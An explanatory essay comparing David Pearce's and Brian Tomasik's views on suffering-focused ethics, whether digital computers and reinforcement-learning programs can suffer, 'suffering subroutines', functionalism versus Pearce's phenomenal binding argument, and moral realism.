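# David Pearce and Brian Tomasik on digital sentience, suffering subroutines and metaethics

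## Who Pearce and Tomasik are and where they disagree

David Pearce, a British philosopher, and Brian Tomasik, an American researcher and essayist, both hold that preventing severe suffering matters more than any other moral aim. Pearce's writings helped persuade Tomasik of this, and Tomasik calls him a friend. They disagree about which things can suffer. Pearce thinks digital computers will never feel anything, while Tomasik thinks even simple computations may suffer to some small degree. They also disagree about metaethics, since Pearce thinks the badness of agony is an objective fact and Tomasik thinks there are no moral truths.

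Pearce went to Oxford on a scholarship, dropped out, and became an independent philosopher. In 1995 he self-published *The Hedonistic Imperative* on the web, a manifesto for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He told Sosis (2023), in *What It's Like to be a Philosopher*, that he wrote it in around six weeks, soon after overcoming the melancholia of his youth. Nick Bostrom, then a young postgraduate and later a founder of the study of existential risk, read it early on and emailed him some objections. In early 1998 the two founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he and Pearce wanted an organization for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement. Pearce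 told Sosis that Bostrom thinks of life as fundamentally good, while he himself thinks of reality itself as fundamentally evil.

Tomasik came to the subject from computing. He earned a degree in computer science at Swarthmore College in 2009, spent four years at Microsoft improving Bing's search results, and in 2013 helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future. The institute is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), which explained that it had come to find the old name "confusing and grandiose". Tomasik began his website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, in 2006. It covers ethics, animal welfare and the far future.

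Tomasik said on a podcast with Pearce that he became interested in utilitarianism at 18 and found Pearce's writings a year later (Perry, 2018, *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence*). Those writings helped make him care more about suffering relative to creating happiness. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, an essay on why he does not work on Pearce's project, Tomasik (2016) calls Pearce's book "one of the key factors" in that change.

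### The shared priority

Utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Pearce holds a strict form of negative utilitarianism, in which the goal is instead to minimise suffering, and happiness has little or no weight of its own. He told Joy (2025), in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, that preventing and finally abolishing unpleasant experience is all that matters ethically. He accepts the label "lexical", which means that happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. His test case is Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, whose delights depend on the torment of one child. Pearce would walk away from it, however many people were enjoying themselves there.

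Tomasik describes his view as close to "regular negative utilitarianism". He prioritizes extreme suffering because he thinks it is so bad that relieving it weighs very heavily in an ordinary utilitarian sum, not because the worst moments have a special claim just for being the worst. He imagines a person who lives 80 extremely pleasant years and endures five seconds of torture. Anyone who judges lives as wholes will call this person well off, but Tomasik judges each moment separately and gives those five seconds very high priority.

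Tomasik told Perry that he holds this view mainly for emotional reasons. He has at times suffered intensely himself, and when he sees others in extreme pain, nothing else seems as urgent. He also mentioned two arguments for it. The first is that many people feel it is bad to create a being who will suffer a lot, but not wrong, or much less wrong, to fail to create a happy one. The second is that one can think of every desire as a debt, which is merely cleared when the desire is satisfied, so a new creature with new desires can at best break even.

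### Why neither man would destroy the world

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson says the most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that it seems to imply that anyone who could kill everyone ought to do it, since a dead planet contains no suffering. Pearce and Tomasik both say that people who share their priority of reducing suffering should not pursue any such aim.

Pearce does not dispute the logic. He told Sosis that he would, "fancifully", press a notional OFF button to end the horrors of Darwinian life, and he told Joy that non-existence would have been better than life full of suffering. But the world has no OFF button, he says, and most people stop listening to anyone who seems to want one. He also rejects trying to persuade people to have no children, because that approach "falls victim to selection pressure". The people who ignore the advice have the children,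 and whatever inclined them to ignore it spreads. Pearce would rather work with religious believers and secular lovers of life, who can both support medicine that makes life less painful. He adds that ordinary utilitarians also face a problem, because a superintelligent machine that applied their theory literally would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure, even if that meant destroying a civilisation that was already very happy.

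Tomasik gave Perry equally practical reasons. He said negative utilitarians who tried to destroy the world would almost certainly fail, and would make other people see reducing suffering as appalling. He compared this to the damage that violent activists have plausibly done to animal rights. Trying to kill everyone who likes being alive would also violate a more general rule he had already defended in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), an essay now on the website of his old institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk. The essay argues that people should help groups with different values when doing so takes little effort, unless those groups prove uncooperative.

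These reasons apply to people whose plans might fail and whose neighbours can object. They would not give someone who was certain of success a reason to hold back, as Pearce more or less concedes in his remark about the button. Neither man shows in his reply that the theory condemns mass killing in itself.

### Biotechnology, or the values of the future

Pearce wants to replace suffering with what he called, on Perry's podcast, "gradients of intelligent wellbeing". Pain warns an animal that something is wrong, and Pearce proposes that differences between good feelings could do the same. If human feeling now runs from minus 10 to plus 10, with zero as neutral, he imagines descendants who live between plus 70 and plus 100. A fall from 95 to 75 would still warn such a person that something was wrong, but 75 would feel better than anything people can experience today.

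Pearce argues that this is possible because a few rare people have a very high "hedonic set-point", the level to which a person's mood tends to return. His usual example is Jo Cameron. Her case is evidence against the view that a life must contain about as much pain as pleasure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a whole population could live that way, and Pearce himself wants researchers to study such people for hidden drawbacks. He expects parents to choose happier genes for their children. For wild animals, he suggests gene drives, engineered genetic changes that spread through a population even when they would ordinarily put their carriers at a disadvantage. He thinks this will take several centuries. His political model is surgical anaesthesia, which was controversial for about 15 years in the nineteenth century before nearly everyone accepted it, without needing to agree on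 moral theory.

Tomasik's 2016 essay, which he describes as "amiable" disagreement, gives several reasons for putting his effort elsewhere. His top reason is that machine intelligence will probably replace biological life within a few hundred years. He puts the chance that most of Earth's biological life disappears in that time at more than half. If it does survive, he sees little gain from an early start on re-engineering the biosphere, because either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will have the means to do it, or civilisation will have advanced and people will find it far easier than anyone would today.

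His next reason applies even if machines have no feelings. If biotechnology did give people lives of graded bliss, they might not keep them. Evolution produced both happiness and suffering, which suggests to Tomasik that the capacity to suffer may bring a competitive advantage. If so, people who retained it could outcompete those who gave it up, unless a single world power stopped such competition. He therefore prefers to work on who will hold power in the future and what they will value. Pearce's expectation about parents is a partial answer, since genes that parents deliberately choose no longer have to win by natural selection. But it does not address competition between societies, or between people and machines, which worries Tomasik most.

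The remaining reasons are about the nearer term. People in rich countries already pay for better moods, so drug companies have probably found the easy improvements. Work on animals is neglected, but this is because people will not make large sacrifices to help them. Tomasik notes that people still argue over whether to use a gene drive on a single kind of insect, the mosquito, to save over a million human lives a year, and he finds it almost unimaginable that they would take greater risks for the insects' own sake. Faster neuroscience could also hasten the arrival of machines that suffer.

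Pearce would keep wild animals and rewrite their biology, to the point of turning predators into herbivores. Tomasik's proposal is much cruder. Humans already shrink animal populations by taking over their habitats, and he would encourage the kinds of development that reduce the number of insects and other invertebrates. He tentatively guesses that humans may already have cut total suffering on Earth by about 10 percent this way. This guess assumes that most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure, and anyone who doubts that will see the decline in animals only as a loss.

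### The terms of the dispute

Consciousness, or sentience, is the capacity to have experiences. A dentist's drill does the same thing to a tooth with or without an anaesthetic, but the patient feels the pain only without one.

Tomasik holds a version of functionalism, the view that being conscious consists in processing information in certain ways, whatever the system is made of. A clock is a clock because it keeps time, whether it uses gears, quartz or falling sand. Functionalists think minds are similar, so a computer that did what a brain does, in the relevant respects, would also be conscious.

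Physicalism is the view that everything real is physical and that the equations of physics fully describe it. When a kettle boils, the boiling is nothing over and above what the water molecules are doing. Both men are physicalists, so neither can settle the argument by appealing to a soul. (Pearce adds an unusual claim, that the stuff which the equations describe is itself experience.)

Emergence is what happens when a complex system has a feature that its parts lack, as when cars form a traffic jam. The jam is weakly emergent, because someone who knew the position and speed of every car, and how each driver reacts, could work out that it would form. A strongly emergent feature couldn't be derived even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts. There are no agreed everyday examples of strong emergence, and physicalists generally hope there are none. If it were possible, Pearce told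 Perry, "all bets are off". He objects that people who expect ordinary computers to become conscious are relying on it.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realism denies this. For a realist, kicking a dog for fun would still be wrong if everybody approved, just as the Earth would still be round if everybody thought it flat. For an anti-realist, its wrongness is more like the value of a banknote, which matters a great deal in practice but would vanish if people stopped caring. Tomasik is an anti-realist. Pearce accepts the label of realist, although the two men disagree about whether Pearce's use of the word "objective" justifies the label.

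### Two separate questions

Which systems can suffer is a separate question from whether suffering is bad as a matter of fact, though the two are easy to confuse. A functionalist can be a moral realist, and someone who thinks that only brains can feel can be an anti-realist. Pearce and Tomasik can agree that a burning animal needs help without agreeing on the status of moral claims.

Their disagreement about which systems can suffer has more immediate practical consequences. Tomasik suspects that suffering may occur even in component processes inside larger programs, which he calls suffering subroutines. If he is right, ending pain in every animal on Earth would still leave some suffering, perhaps most of it. Pearce holds that digital computers cannot join many small experiences into a single mind, which he calls phenomenal binding. Digital computers would then contain no subject that can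 suffer, and time spent on their welfare would be better spent helping creatures that do feel.

Tomasik argues in his essay that even people who side with Pearce should hedge. If *p* is the probability that digital minds can suffer, and *N* is the ratio of machine suffering to biological suffering in the future if they can, then the expected amount of machine suffering is larger than the biological amount whenever *N* is larger than 1/*p*. Tomasik gives no figures, but as an illustration, if *p* is 1 percent, *N* would need to be only a little over 100. This comparison alone does not settle what to do, because it also matters whether anyone alive now can affect how machines fare later, and whether one is willing to let an unlikely but enormous harm outrank suffering that is certainly happening today.

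Pearce could answer that *p* is too small to matter, because he thinks conscious digital computers would require strong emergence. But he does not treat it as zero. He admitted to Joy that he might be mistaken about binding, and that if so, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed". On Perry's podcast, for instance, he raised the idea of offloading "the nasty side of life" onto software, which can already learn to avoid damage and, he believes, does so without feeling any pain. If Tomasik is right about computation, that might only move the suffering to the software.

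## Tomasik's functionalism and the idea of suffering subroutines

Tomasik thinks people use the word "consciousness" for a loose cluster of things that brains do, such as learning from experience, passing information from one part to another, storing memories and reporting on their own state. He does not think it names a single ingredient that a system either has or lacks. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) compares it to the word "table". No single feature makes something a table, and two people can agree on everything about a borderline object's shape and use but still disagree about whether it is a table.

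Tomasik suggests that people have a kind of "sentience classifier", like the brain machinery for spotting faces. It responds strongly to a talking human and less strongly to a bird, and even a crude pattern can trigger it faintly, as when someone sees a face in a piece of toast. He imagines a program that stores either "happy" or "sad" under the label "mood", checks the stored value, and smiles or cries accordingly. If consciousness meant awareness of one's own inner states, this program would have a trace of it. He would not call it conscious to any appreciable degree, because checking a stored value is one of the most basic things software does. He therefore proposes applying many tests at once and counting a system that passes only some of them as less conscious.

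Tomasik argues from evolution against a sharp cutoff for sentience. If sentience had begun suddenly at some point in the history of animals, two wholly unconscious parents must once have had a fully conscious child. But children differ only slightly from their parents, and small changes rarely transform how a brain works. One possible objection is that consciousness could be like freezing, where a small drop in temperature turns a liquid solid. Tomasik replies that neuroscientists have found no species at which brains start to work in a fundamentally different way. This is good evidence that the abilities of brains grew gradually, but it counts against a sudden start to consciousness only if consciousness consists in those abilities, which Pearce denies.

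### Does everything count a little?

Tomasik says that everything is conscious to some degree, including electrons. A functionalist need not agree, because a property can come in degrees and still be completely absent from some things. Luke Muehlhauser, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pressed him on this in its *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016). They agreed that consciousness is a matter of function and has no sharp boundary, but Muehlhauser thinks a system needs certain features, working together in the right way, before it has any consciousness at all.

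Tomasik pictures concepts as regions in a space with many dimensions, where a thing fits a concept better the closer it lies to the region's centre. A human might fit "conscious" at 99 percent and an electron at 0.01 percent, but nothing scores zero because nothing is infinitely far from the centre. Muehlhauser called this view "pan-everythingism about everything" and objected that nobody uses other concepts this way. For example, someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel slightly fond of sea slugs.

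Tomasik agreed that people ignore such remote cases in ordinary speech. He thinks they matter to an agent trying to maximise something, because tiny amounts can add up. The universe contains roughly 10^80 electrons, so even a minute moral weight for each might make a large total. This explains why any such weight would matter, but it gives no reason to think electrons have any. A concept can be fuzzy and still not apply to electrons at all, and Muehlhauser's way of drawing its boundary is consistent with everything else the two men agreed on.

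Tomasik finds it unappealing that suffering in basic physics might outweigh everything else, so in practice he gives some influence to several moral theories, like parties in a parliament, and lets them compromise. He also says that how much to care is up to each person. He wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) as a conversation between himself and a sceptic called Alice. When Alice asks why she shouldn't just care about humans and perhaps some animals, he tells her she can. But if she values certain processes in a brain, he thinks she should ask herself why she ignores similar ones elsewhere.

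### Three wordings of one view

Tomasik has at different times described himself as a reductionist, an eliminativist and a panpsychist about consciousness. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he argues that these positions differ only in their words and in the pictures they bring to mind. They sound incompatible because a reductionist says that consciousness is certain physical processes, an eliminativist wants to drop the concept, and a panpsychist finds consciousness everywhere.

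Tomasik compares consciousness to *élan vital*, the special force that people once thought living things must contain. Someone who understands the biology could say that *élan vital* is just the set of properties that define life, drop the term as too vague to be useful, or say that everything has a trace of it, since even atoms respond to their surroundings. None of these choices changes what anyone expects to see under a microscope. However, he thinks the wording affects people's sympathies, and he recommends eliminativism as "training wheels" for those who call themselves reductionists but keep slipping back into thinking of consciousness as something extra. His panpsychism differs from Pearce's belief that experience is the stuff of the world, because Tomasik adds nothing to the physical description.

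He first presented eliminativism as a proposal about vocabulary, and insisted that it did not deny consciousness. By 2015 he was leaning towards a blunter version, whose mantra is that we are not conscious "but only think we are". He explains this by starting from what he takes to be the usual scientific picture: signals enter the brain, the brain processes them, this produces consciousness, and the person then comes to believe that they are conscious. Tomasik removes the third step and leaves the rest alone. The brain still ends up with the same belief, and the person still insists on it to other people. In his view that belief is all anyone needs to explain. (He treats the apparent unity of experience in the same way.)

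He compares experiences to the folder icons on a computer screen. An icon is a useful, simplified picture of something complicated on the disk, though there is no little folder inside the machine. He thinks pain is likewise the brain's simplified picture of its own complicated activity. He denies that there is an extra quality of painfulness beyond what the brain is doing, but he doesn't deny that something happens when someone is in pain, or that it matters.

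### Where the phrase came from

A subroutine is a section of a program that does one job, such as sorting a list, though Tomasik's "suffering subroutines" can also be component processes in systems other than software. In 2009 the researcher Carl Shulman introduced him to the idea that such processes might matter ethically, and Tomasik coined the phrase in a 2011 post on the web forum Felicifia. He liked the alliteration with "sentient simulations", his name for deliberate models of organisms that are accurate enough to count as conscious. A scientist who simulated a mouse in enough detail to study its fear would have made a sentient simulation, whereas a suffering subroutine would be a by-product of a program run for another purpose. Shulman prefers "sentient subroutines", since some of them might be happy.

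In the 2013 dialogue, Tomasik makes the case from global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness. In his version, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming information at the same time and form coalitions that compete for attention. The brain broadcasts the winning coalition's message to all its other parts, which update their memories and their inclinations to act. According to the theory, this broadcast is consciousness. The person then acts, new sensations arrive, and the cycle repeats about ten times a second.

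Tomasik points out that news organisations do much the same thing. Reporters investigate many stories at once, the stories compete for airtime, and the winners are broadcast to millions of people, who remember them and change what they do. Stock exchanges broadcast prices to trading programs, which adjust in response. When Alice asks whether he means that news reports and stock exchanges are conscious, he says he doesn't know, but that people should take the possibility seriously. He expects a future superintelligent machine to contain closer matches, such as teams of programs that research physics in parallel and compete for computing time. Its designers might be able to motivate these teams with either degrees of pleasure or temporary relief from discomfort, so thinking about the difference beforehand could matter.

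The weak point in the argument is its extension from human brains to other systems. Global workspace theory is a theory of which information in a human brain is conscious. Tomasik cites, in a footnote, a summary of a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, according to which it would be "a big leap" to conclude that any system with a workspace is conscious. Tomasik makes the leap because he thinks consciousness is nothing more than operations like those of a workspace.

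Tomasik argues that if a brain contains many processes that suffer, nobody notices them because they have too little influence on the parts of the brain that speak and form lasting memories. He cites the sedative midazolam, which doctors use for endoscopies. German doctors reported in a survey that patients on the drug moaned, sometimes screamed, and had to be held down, yet most remembered nothing afterwards. The example shows that a person can suffer and later be unable to report it. But these patients were awake and protesting at the time, so it is poor evidence that part of a brain can suffer while the person feels fine.

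### Programs that learn from reward

Tomasik's 2014 paper applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. He argues that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs carry out a simplified version of something that is important in animal minds and directly relevant to welfare. He concludes that even the programs of 2014, which did things like play backgammon and schedule elevators, deserved "a very small but nonzero degree" of moral consideration.

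The resemblance to animals is closest in how the learning works. A common method calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total future reward the program predicted from its old situation, V(s′) is the total it predicts from the new one, and r is the reward it received on the way. The factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than predicted, and the program becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain track the same quantity. Tomasik distinguishes dopamine from pleasure and links pleasure to r, not δ, because a trained animal's dopamine spikes at the signal that food is coming, while the enjoyment mostly comes with eating.

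He guessed, using a number he admitted he made up, that each step of learning in a fruit fly, which has 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more than a step in one of these programs. A computer can run thousands of steps in the time a fly takes for one, so all the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Since the world has around ten billion billion insects, he thought they were by far the greater concern, at least until such programs became more sophisticated and much more common.

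It is also unclear whether such a program is enjoying itself. A program that balances a pole might get 0 at each step while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, so it might seem only ever to be punished. If 2 is added to every reward, it gets 2 for a standing pole and 1 for a fallen one. When the program runs for a fixed number of steps, *T*, adding a constant *c* to each reward raises the total for every course of action by *Tc*, so the best course of action stays the same and the program behaves exactly as before. Tomasik finds it absurd that adding a constant to the rewards could turn suffering into happiness.

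He considers other ways to distinguish pain from pleasure. Perhaps an experience is bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. A program that could end its own run early would do so if its rewards were all negative. But Tomasik could still tell pain from pleasure if he knew exactly when he was going to die, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps pain is what an agent avoids and pleasure what it seeks, but the program could equally be described as seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. Animal brains may have partly separate systems for pain and pleasure, while the simple program uses a single number for both. Tomasik recognises that the difficulty of separating the two undermines the paper's advice that researchers train programs with rewards instead of punishments where they can. He suggests caution about running vast numbers of such programs even when all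 their rewards are positive.

### Twenty processes and one disk

Counting preferences is no easier. Tomasik imagines 20 computer processes that write to the same region of a hard disk, one after another. If each process "wants" its own pattern of bits to stay there, the first 19 preferences are frustrated when the next process overwrites the pattern, and the last is frustrated when somebody throws the disk away. But one could just as well say that each process "wants" the disk to hold some pattern or other, in which case all 20 preferences are satisfied for as long as the disk lasts.

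Nothing about the disk shows which description is right, because the process only writes some bits and stops. A person's behavior usually provides more evidence. For example, a job applicant who sends the hiring committee cookies probably wants the job, and doesn't merely want the committee to have accurate information. Tomasik compares simple systems to a waist-high boulder on a beach, which is a little like a table and a little like a chair. A tablecloth would make it more like a table, but the bare boulder isn't clearly either. Similarly, he thinks a simple learning program is neither clearly happy nor clearly in pain.

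He proposes using all the descriptions at once, by multiplying how good or bad things would be if each one were true by how well it fits, then adding up the results. Being killed might score −100 for a creature with serious goals, for example, but "has serious goals" fits a video-game enemy so poorly that killing one hardly matters. Someone still has to decide how well "wants this exact pattern" fits a disk process, which Tomasik says involves subjective moral judgment. He also has no good rule for what counts as one process. It could be a company, one of its departments, a worker in that department, or one of the competing parts of the worker's brain.

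These uncertainties lie behind what he calls "suffering in paradise". A future civilisation might simulate people who are always happy and never feel pain. Their simulated brains would still contain signals that compete for control and lose, and the computers' operating systems would still shut down processes before they finish. If these count as suffering, the simulation would contain a great deal of it without its inhabitants noticing. It might even contain more suffering than a galaxy of paperclip factories, because brains have more sophisticated parts than factory robots do. Someone who cared a lot about such processes might therefore focus more on how much computation the future will contain than on how kind its rulers will be.

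Tomasik isn't sure that he cares a lot about simple software. He says it doesn't move him emotionally, and that he feels more for a system like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and more still for insects and other animals. He thinks animal-like programs matter orders of magnitude more than ordinary software for the same amount of computation. But there may be orders of magnitude more ordinary software, and he says he is very undecided about whether its total moral weight would be large or trivial.

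### The bit-flipper and the pilot whale

On the podcast, Perry asked Tomasik about a machine with a single, very strong preference to flip a bit back and forth. Tomasik said the preference has some moral significance, because he cares about preferences as well as feelings, but that he weighs minds by their sophistication. He thinks a simple program's preference matters very little because almost nothing is going on in the program to support it, whereas a lot goes on in a human brain when a person wants something.

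Perry then asked what would happen if the bit-flipper were a superintelligence. Tomasik said he would give its wish significant weight, though perhaps not enough to override seven billion humans, because the weight he gives a brain grows more slowly than its size. He had mentioned one possible rule to Muehlhauser, weighting by the square root of the number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion neurons, so one person would equal about 930 fruit flies under this rule, compared with 860,000 by a straight count. This rule stops one enormous mind from outweighing everyone else, but it also shifts much weight towards very small minds, which are far more numerous.

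Pearce would give the bit-flipper no weight, because he thinks preferences matter only through their effects on pleasure and pain, and that a digital computer feels neither. He also rejects sophistication as the measure of how much an animal matters. His example is the pilot whale, which has a substantially larger brain than a human, with larger pain and pleasure centres. He doesn't think pilot whales are more intelligent than humans, but he considers it an open question whether they feel more intensely. If they do, he says, their worst experiences matter more than ours.

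Pearce's standard fits the common conviction that agony is no less bad in someone who can't reflect on it. It is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how to compare the intensity of a whale's pain with a human's, and the size of a brain region is only a rough clue. Tomasik's standard is easier to apply to machines, but it could give a clever creature's mild disappointment more weight than it deserves. He told Perry that he was still significantly uncertain about how to compare brains of different complexity, and about how much thoughts about one's own mental states contribute to consciousness.

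### Can anyone be wrong about suffering?

In *Against Functionalism* (2017), Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical description of experience, objects that functionalism, including Tomasik's, cannot define suffering in a way that settles disagreements. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also thinks minds are computations, has been confident that animals are not conscious because they lack the right kind of self-reflection. Johnson asks what could show that either man is mistaken if there is no fact about what suffering is. Their disagreement about animals also makes it unlikely that they could agree about machines.

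He adds that it isn't clear which computation a physical object is carrying out. The moving kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn simulate a person being tortured under some contrived interpretation, but not under others. Tomasik himself has written that computations depend on the observer in this way.

Johnson reports that Tomasik replied that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others, which presumably rules out the popcorn example. He also reports that Tomasik, when asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, cited its fit with people's empathy, principles of non-discrimination and cognitive science, and said that people compare definitions of justice in a similar way. Johnson answered that opinions will converge only if there is a truth to converge on. Tomasik told Muehlhauser that watching how both their intuitions changed as they learned more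 facts might give a little evidence about whose were better.

In the comments under *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, a forum copy of Johnson's essay, one commenter proposed testing whether an agent is happy by how quickly it works. The commenter reasoned that an agent that usually does well has more to lose by wasting time, so it should hurry. Tomasik replied that a person may eat ice cream faster than usual after a breakup and still be miserable. People can learn more from the research about what the agent is doing, but they still have to decide whether to call it happiness.

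Johnson has identified a real drawback of Tomasik's view. Two people who both want to reduce suffering could know all the same facts and still work against each other, and on his view neither would be making a factual mistake. But this doesn't show that the view is false, because the convenience of a theory that settled every dispute about machines is no evidence that such a theory exists.

Magnus Vinding, a friend of Tomasik's who wrote with Pearce as his editor, thinks the view fails in the much simpler case of a person being tortured. In *Consciousness Realism*, Vinding (2016) argues that what the torture is like for the victim is as much a fact about the world as the pressure of a gas, and that nothing an observer decides can change it. If Tomasik were right, Vinding says, nobody would be wrong to call the victim's suffering happiness, and people who took that seriously could do terrible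 things. He also thinks it makes no sense to call consciousness an illusion, because having an illusion is itself an experience.

Tomasik's eliminativist essay, which Vinding was partly answering, addresses both points. He says an illusion requires only a false belief or some other false representation, which a physical system can have without being conscious. On torture, he gives the example of a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Its brain broadcasts alarm signals, its body releases stress hormones, and it tries to escape and forms powerful memories of the ordeal. All of this happens whatever anyone calls it. Tomasik says that reading the list moves him almost as much as thinking of the fish as being in agony. He adds that followers of Descartes could cut up a struggling dog because they believed it lacked some special inner thing, an excuse that an eliminativist doesn't have.

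This answers the worry that observers could wish torture away, since they can't wish away what is happening in the victim's brain. Vinding could still object that the list leaves out how torture feels, which is the one thing that makes it terrible. Tomasik thinks the feeling is already on the list, under another description. He concedes that a purely physical view is dispassionate, and that people have to imagine themselves in the victim's place to appreciate how awful torture is.

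The dispute also affects what researchers should look for. Vinding wants them to find the physical basis of conscious states and complains that on Tomasik's view there is nothing to find. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *no ghost in the machine* treats a similar view as grounds for hope. It predicts that plans to protect the welfare of AI systems will fail if they assume that consciousness is a definite fact to be discovered. It also predicts that people will eventually solve some questions about machine consciousness and stop asking the others.

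## Pearce's binding argument against conscious digital computers

When a person looks at a red square, different parts of the visual system may handle the colour and the shape, but the person sees one red square. The philosophical paper *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* explains that the question of how this happens is known as the binding problem. Pearce bases his case against conscious digital computers on this problem. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he distinguishes local binding, which joins features into an object, from global binding, which joins objects into a scene experienced by one self. By binding, he means the unity of the experience itself, not just a brain's ability to use information about colour and shape together.

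His argument has three premises:

1. Physicalism is true, so strong emergence is impossible.
2. A mind is a bound whole. Someone who sees a cat on a lawn has one experience containing both, and not a separate speck of experience for each patch of colour.
3. A digital computer consists of separate physical states, its bits, and sending signals between them does not join them into a whole.

Pearce concludes that no digital computer has a mind, however clever its program.

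Vinding and Pearce (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, agree on the step from the first two premises to the third. If a mind is itself something physical and is a unity, then a complete physical description must also contain a unity. Anyone who thinks a computer has a mind should therefore be able to point to the single physical thing that is that mind.

### Pixels of experience

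The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington pointed out early in the twentieth century that physics describes how an electron behaves, but not what it is in itself. Most physicalists assume that whatever the equations describe has no experience, so they have to explain why some arrangements of it, such as brains, feel like anything. This is the "hard problem" of consciousness. Pearce drops the assumption and thinks that the world's basic fields are themselves experience, mostly in specks far too simple to be minds, which the psychologist William James called "mind dust". He calls this view non-materialist physicalism, a term he takes from the philosopher Grover Maxwell.

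Pearce thinks the whole world consists of experience, including computers, but he denies that the experience in a computer adds up to a subject. He imagines replacing every 0 and 1 in a computer with a tiny "pixel" of experience and running the program as before. The pixels would switch on and off in the right order, but no subject would experience them together. He calls such a system a micro-experiential zombie. In his view, running the code faster, making it more complicated or arranging the pixels as a neural network would not change this. He adds that a computer works only because each bit stays definitely 0 or definitely 1, so the program would not run if the bits blended into one another.

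Pearce's conclusion does not depend on his unusual view of matter. If bits have no experience, a computer has none, and if each bit has a little, the computer contains only tiny, separate experiences. Either way, though, Pearce assumes that a mind would have to come from bits blending together, which functionalists reject because they think it comes from what the bits do.

### What patients with broken binding lose

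Pearce explains what binding is for by describing people who have partly lost it. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, so at a football match they might see one player but never all 22. People with akinetopsia can't see motion, so an approaching car seems to be in one place and then in a nearer one, without moving between them. Pearce also mentions severe schizophrenia, in which the sense of being a single self can break down.

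Pearce imagines a pride of lions approaching a grazing animal that has both visual disorders. The animal sees only one of the lions, which gets closer without appearing to move. Today such an animal would soon be eaten. But if the rest of the herd had no binding at all, he argues, this animal would have an immense advantage, because it would only need to outrun the others. He thinks evolution favoured binding for this reason.

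These disorders show how much an animal gains by combining information. They are weaker evidence about the unity of experience, because the patients lose both unified experience and the ability to combine information. Someone who can see only one player also can't count the players or avoid running into them. Driverless cars now track many vehicles and pedestrians at once, and engineers can explain how without supposing that the car has a unified experience of the street.

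Progress in AI has gone against one of Pearce's predictions. In *Quantum computing*, a conference abstract, Pearce (2010) predicted that digital computers would "never be able efficiently to perform complex real-world tasks" that require binding. By 2021 he was saying that programmers have "workarounds", and he told Joy that recent progress in AI had "blindsided" him. Capable machines may still feel nothing, but their success makes it less likely that animals needed unified experience, rather than just well-organised information, to escape from lions.

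### Could the United States be one mind?

Pearce's best-known example is about whether signals can join separate things into a mind. On the podcast with Perry, he asked listeners to imagine the people of the United States carrying out any computation they liked by exchanging electromagnetic signals, which travel much faster than signals in the brain. He sees no way for the country to become a subject of experience unless physicalism is false. If every American felt a pinprick at the same moment, he thinks there would be hundreds of millions of small pains but no larger mind in agony.

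The example is well chosen because nobody doubts that the parts are conscious or that they can communicate. In Vinding's starker version, lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart exchange flashes. He asks where the resulting mind would be, and also how many minds there would be, since the same flashes could belong to countless overlapping computations.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Pearce finds absurd. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Pearce admits he can't disprove this, but says such a mind would be "a miracle in all but name".

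Unity would be a miracle only if it were something more than what the signals do. A functionalist thinks that a mind follows from signalling as a traffic jam follows from the movement of cars, although nobody can yet show how. Pearce's example illustrates how hard this is to believe but does not refute it. Tomasik already takes seriously the idea that a news organisation might be slightly conscious, so he has no special reason to reject the same idea about a country.

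### Why people are not zombies too

The same reasoning seems to apply to people. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each enclosed in its own membrane. Most synapses are chemical, with a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres between the neurons. When someone sees a cat, neurons that detect edges, colours and movement fire at the same time in different places, but nothing on a brain scan corresponds to the whole cat. If separate parts can't form a mind by signalling, people should be micro-experiential zombies too.

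Pearce raises this objection himself. He thinks physicalists can answer it only by denying that neurons are as separate as they look, since people plainly have unified experiences. He suggests that what neuroscientists record as neurons firing together is actually a rapid series of quantum superpositions. A superposition is a single state that combines different possible states. An electron can be in a superposition of spinning up and spinning down, for example, without secretly doing one or the other. Pearce thinks superpositions involving many neurons could be the physical wholes his argument requires. In his interview with Vinding, he called this "only a conjecture, not an affirmation of belief" and agreed that it sounds crazy.

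This answer has a gap regardless of how long such states could last. In standard quantum mechanics, a superposition combines alternative states of the same system, such as a neuron firing and the same neuron not firing. It does not by itself join a neuron for "red" to a neuron for "square". Parts that have no separate states of their own are entangled, which is a different property, and Pearce says that entanglement is everywhere in nature. He also believes that the entire universe is in one superposition, but he doesn't think it is a mind. So he needs a further reason why some quantum wholes are minds and others aren't.

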